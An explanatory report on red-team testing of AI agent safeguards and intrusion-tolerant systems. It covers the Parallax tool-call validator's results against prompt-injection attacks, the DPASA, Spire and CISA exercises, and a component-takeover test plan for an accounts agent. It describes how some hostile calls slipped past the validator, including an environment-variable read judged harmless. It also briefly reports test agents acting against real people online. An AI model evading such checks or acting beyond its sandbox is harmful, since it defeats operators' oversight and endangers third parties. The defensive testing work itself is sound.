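The main test used 280 hostile calls in nine groups, including 37 taken from chains of tool calls, 32 disguised commands and 26 attacks on the validator itself. Other groups, such as "direct injection" and "indirect injection", are named for how an attacker would have persuaded the model, but that matters little here because the validator receives only the resulting call. Fokou also sent 50 legitimate calls from ordinary programming work, such as installing software packages.

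| | No validation | Default settings | Maximum security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile calls that passed, out of 280 | 280 | 3 | 0 |
| Legitimate calls blocked, out of 50 | Not applicable | 0 | 18 |

The default and maximum-security settings differ in how they use a small classifier trained to recognise prompt injections. The classifier often mistakes harmless emails and files for attacks, so the default settings send seven kinds of action to a separate language model instead. The maximum-security settings use the classifier for everything.

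Blocking 18 of 50 legitimate calls would make most agents unusable. If each call has an independent 36% chance of being blocked, a job with ten calls finishes uninterrupted only about 1% of the time. The default result, with no false alarms, is much better, but 50 calls are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true rate were 6%, a sample of 50 would contain none about 5% of the time.

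The three hostile calls that passed also differ in how much harm they could do. One deleted a temporary file, and another sent data to a plausible-looking web address. The third listed the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. The separate model had classified this call as harmless because it only read information. An operator should work out what each call that passes would let an attacker do next.

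### What the block rate leaves out

Early tests of Parallax exposed missing rules for credential files, system files and Parallax's own files. Fokou closed these gaps and added 17 patterns for dangerous commands before reporting the results above. Fixing what a test finds is good practice, but the 98.9% block rate now partly measures how well the rules fit attacks Fokou already knew about. An operator should hold back some test attacks until its rules are final.

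Someone other than the deployment's designers should write the attacks used to test it. *Testing a collaborative DDoS defense in a red team/blue team exercise*, which describes an exercise from 2002 and 2003, notes that the designers of a security system usually have to play both attacker and defender. Separate teams produce harder and more realistic tests, but such exercises are rare because they are expensive.

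Testing each call separately can also miss harm that builds up over several calls. Each of Fokou's test records specifies a single call and the verdict it should receive. For the accounts agent, a £4,800 payment to a registered supplier should pass. To check the daily limit, the tester has to keep sending such payments until the broker refuses one, then add up the money that left. Likewise, a test of harmful scripts has to include both writing and running them.

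The test also had no human approvers. Fokou wrote 12 cases that might need human approval, but earlier checks settled eight of them. The test program supplied the human answer for the other four, so the test did not show what happens when a real clerk is tired or absent.

Finally, the tester should repeat the attacks after using up any daily allowance. Once Parallax's separate model reaches its daily limit, the system falls back on its fixed rules, patterns and classifier. Fokou considers it safe in that state. But the separate model stopped 73 of the 280 attacks, and some of those might get through without it.

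### DPASA's twelve-hour test

Older intrusion-tolerant systems have faced harder tests, in which a red team of skilled attackers tried to stop the whole system from working. DPASA, the military information service with four differently built quadrants, had to keep working through 12 hours of such attacks.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Joint Battlespace Infosphere (JBI) Demonstration/Validation Exercise* (2006) describes how the laboratory set up the test. Two red teams attacked, one from a private company and the other from the National Security Agency and Sandia National Laboratories. DPASA's builders defended it, and a third group refereed. The laboratory first ran the exercise on a relatively unprotected version of the service, for comparison.

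Trained military staff used the service to plan air missions and coordinate an airlift, doing 72 hours of work in 12. The laboratory had listed the messages that the staff's programs needed to exchange, when each was due, and which were essential to the mission. Referees scored the service by the share of the mission it completed, so a break-in that delayed nothing did not lower the score. An accounts department could score itself by the share of correct bills paid on time to the right account.

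In the comparison exercise, the red team connected directly to an internal network because the organisers wanted to simulate an insider and didn't want the attackers to spend their time on the firewall. The reasoning for skipping the model is the same.

The Air Force report doesn't give the final scores, so the exercise is more useful as a model for testing than as evidence that DPASA passed. *Balancing Cost and Assurance in System Development* (Schantz and Hugues, 2006) describes an easier check that the engineers made first. They listed what an attacker might want, traced the paths to each goal, and added defences to any path that didn't have at least two overlapping ones. A company can do the same for an agent in an afternoon with a whiteboard.

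### Spire against a commercial system

The test of Spire, a control system for power grids, has published results. Such systems collect readings from field devices and send them commands, such as opening a circuit breaker. Spire replicates the central server so that one hostile copy can't issue false commands.

*Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid* (Babay, Schultz and colleagues, 2019) reports that a team from Sandia attacked Spire and a commercial system in April 2017. The attackers started in the office network of a simulated power company and received more access whenever they got stuck.

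| Attackers' position | Commercial system | Spire |
|---|---|---|
| Office network | Took control of a field device within a few hours | Could not see the system after a couple of hours |
| Control network | Showed operators false readings and blocked true ones | Two days of attacks failed |
| One of Spire's four replicas | Not applicable | Could not disrupt the service, even with full control of that machine |

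Spire's developers could watch but not intervene, so the result reflects the design and not their quick reactions. On the third day, the attackers also had Spire's source code. They shut down one replica's network software, which had no effect, and then tried altered versions of that software.

Replication was only one reason the system withstood the attacks. Over the first two days, encryption and fixed lists matching machines to network addresses stopped most of them. Babay and colleagues think that without this setup the attackers could probably have halted the service without touching the replicated software. An up-to-date operating system then blocked two attempts to gain full control of the replica, before the organisers gave the attackers that control.

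The comparison was also somewhat generous to Spire. The commercial system followed official US recommendations but was otherwise undefended, according to SERDP-ESTCP, the US defence research programme behind the project. The attackers received only one replica, the number that four replicas are designed to withstand. Babay and colleagues accept that a longer attack might have caused damage.

An operator can copy the Spire test by giving attackers access gradually. If the attackers in that test had stayed in the office network, it would have shown only that Spire was hard to reach.

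### How long until someone notices?

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has run exercises that measured how quickly an organisation responds, which neither the Parallax tests nor the Spire test did. In one, its red team broke into a federal agency and remained undetected throughout the first phase. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that nobody noticed for five months. The target agency had no warning of the exercise, so the result is more realistic than one from a test that staff expect.

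The agency had to combine logs from its computers, internal network, outside connections and login system to work out how far the intruders had got. Companies that keep only their agent's logs would struggle to do the same.

An alert may not help if nobody acts on it. In exercises that CISA disclosed in August 2026, one organisation's security staff stopped the intrusion within minutes, while another's received alerts but largely let the attack continue, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). A test should therefore measure the time until someone with the authority to act understands the problem, rather than the time until the first alert.

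### A test plan for the accounts agent

The company first builds a copy of the deployment with invented suppliers and a test account at the bank. The copy should have no route to the outside world, because the UK AI Security Institute's test agents acted against real people over an open internet connection. The tester then takes over one component at a time:

- **Model:** A script replaces it and sends whatever tool calls the tester chooses.
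- **PDF converter:** The tester makes it return inflated amounts.
- **Memory:** The tester adds a false account number to the supplier notes.
- **Bank token:** The tester copies it and uses it from another computer.
- **Tool broker:** The tester gets administrator access to its machine.

For each takeover, the company records four things. The worst loss is the most money or data the tester could have taken before someone intervened. Time to notice runs from the takeover until a responsible person understands that something is wrong. Time to restore runs from then until the agent again handles a set of known invoices correctly, since a successful restart doesn't prove that the agent is clean. Work lost is the legitimate work that staff must repeat, check or do by hand.

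Suppose the broker pays only registered accounts and at most £10,000 a day. The bank token itself works for any account, up to the bank's own limit of £25,000 a day, and a clerk reads the bank statement once a week. The results might look like this (all figures are illustrative):

| Component | Worst loss | Time to notice | Time to restore | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | £70,000 to a dishonest registered supplier | 7 days | 1 hour | A week of payments to check |
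| PDF converter | £20,000 overpaid, mostly refundable | 2 days, when a supplier calls | 4 hours | Two days of invoices to reread |
| Memory | None, because the broker holds the payment | 14 days, when the bill falls due | 3 hours | About 20 changes to the notes |
| Bank token | £25,000 to any account | 1 day, when the bank reports a new device | 2 hours | A morning's payments delayed |
| Tool broker | £175,000 to any account | 7 days | 2 days | Two days of paying bills by hand |

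The most useful finding is that having the clerk read the statement every day limits the damage from a hostile broker as well as from a hostile model. It cuts the worst loss from a hostile broker to £25,000 and needs no new software. The company should also have the bank restrict the token to registered suppliers.

Testers find only the attacks they think of, so the company should also calculate the worst loss that the limits allow. If a tester misdirects £30,000 but the limits would allow £70,000, the table should show £70,000. For data, the equivalent is the number of records the component could read before anyone noticed.

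Tests that take over one component at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Five components make ten pairs, and the company should start with those that share a machine, a password or an administrator, since one intrusion could give an attacker both components. Verissimo and colleagues recommend injecting attacks to check a design's assumptions. Here, the company could check that someone who controls the model can't also edit the supplier register.

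The results also go out of date, because a new model, tool or permission can change any row. Schantz and Hugues warn that the cost of checking a system recurs with every upgrade. A company could rerun the scripted attacks automatically after each change and run the unannounced exercise once or twice a year.

### What tolerance costs

Delay is the easiest drawback to measure. Decisions made by Parallax's fixed rules took less than a millisecond, and Fokou expects these rules to be enough for most legitimate actions. Decisions made by the patterns and classifier took a median of 1.9 seconds, mostly because of slow start-up that Fokou expects to fix. Those made by the separate model took a median of 2.1 seconds, and about one in 100 took 4.8 seconds or longer.

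Nobody would notice a two-second delay on a supplier payment. For a coding agent that makes 500 tool calls, a delay of 1.9 seconds on every call would add about 16 minutes, but delaying only a tenth of the calls would add less than two minutes.

Replication needn't slow a system down much. In a six-day trial at a disused power plant in 2018, Spire's screens showed changes faster than the plant's commercial system did. The main drawbacks were that Spire needed six servers, where a conventional system has a main server and a backup, and that engineers spent a week on site setting it up.

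Extra model calls matter more for agents. Self-Anchored Consensus, a discussion method, needed 91 calls for one question. That would be excessive for a £20 stationery bill but might be reasonable for a £200,000 contract.

Blocked work and false alarms take up staff time. If a company makes 400 payments a month and its broker blocks legitimate ones as often as Agent-Sentry did (4.9%), a clerk has about 20 to sort out each month. If the company also runs 20 agent sessions a day, a tampering detector with the lowest false-alarm rate (5%) would raise about one false alarm a day. At 15 minutes each, investigating them would take about 90 hours a year.

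Large projects cost far more. DPASA took about 25 people two and a half years and cost $11 million, which only an organisation such as an air force could justify.

The test table helps a company decide which safeguards are worth their cost. Suppose reading the bank statement takes ten minutes of the clerk's time, at £30 an hour. Reading it daily instead of weekly costs about £1,600 more a year and cuts the worst loss from a hostile broker by £150,000. Counting only that benefit, the change pays for itself if the chance of such a takeover is above about 1% a year. Suppose replicating the broker would cost another £6,000 a year. Once the clerk reads the statement daily, replication can save at most £25,000, so it would pay for itself only if the chance of a takeover were above 24% a year.
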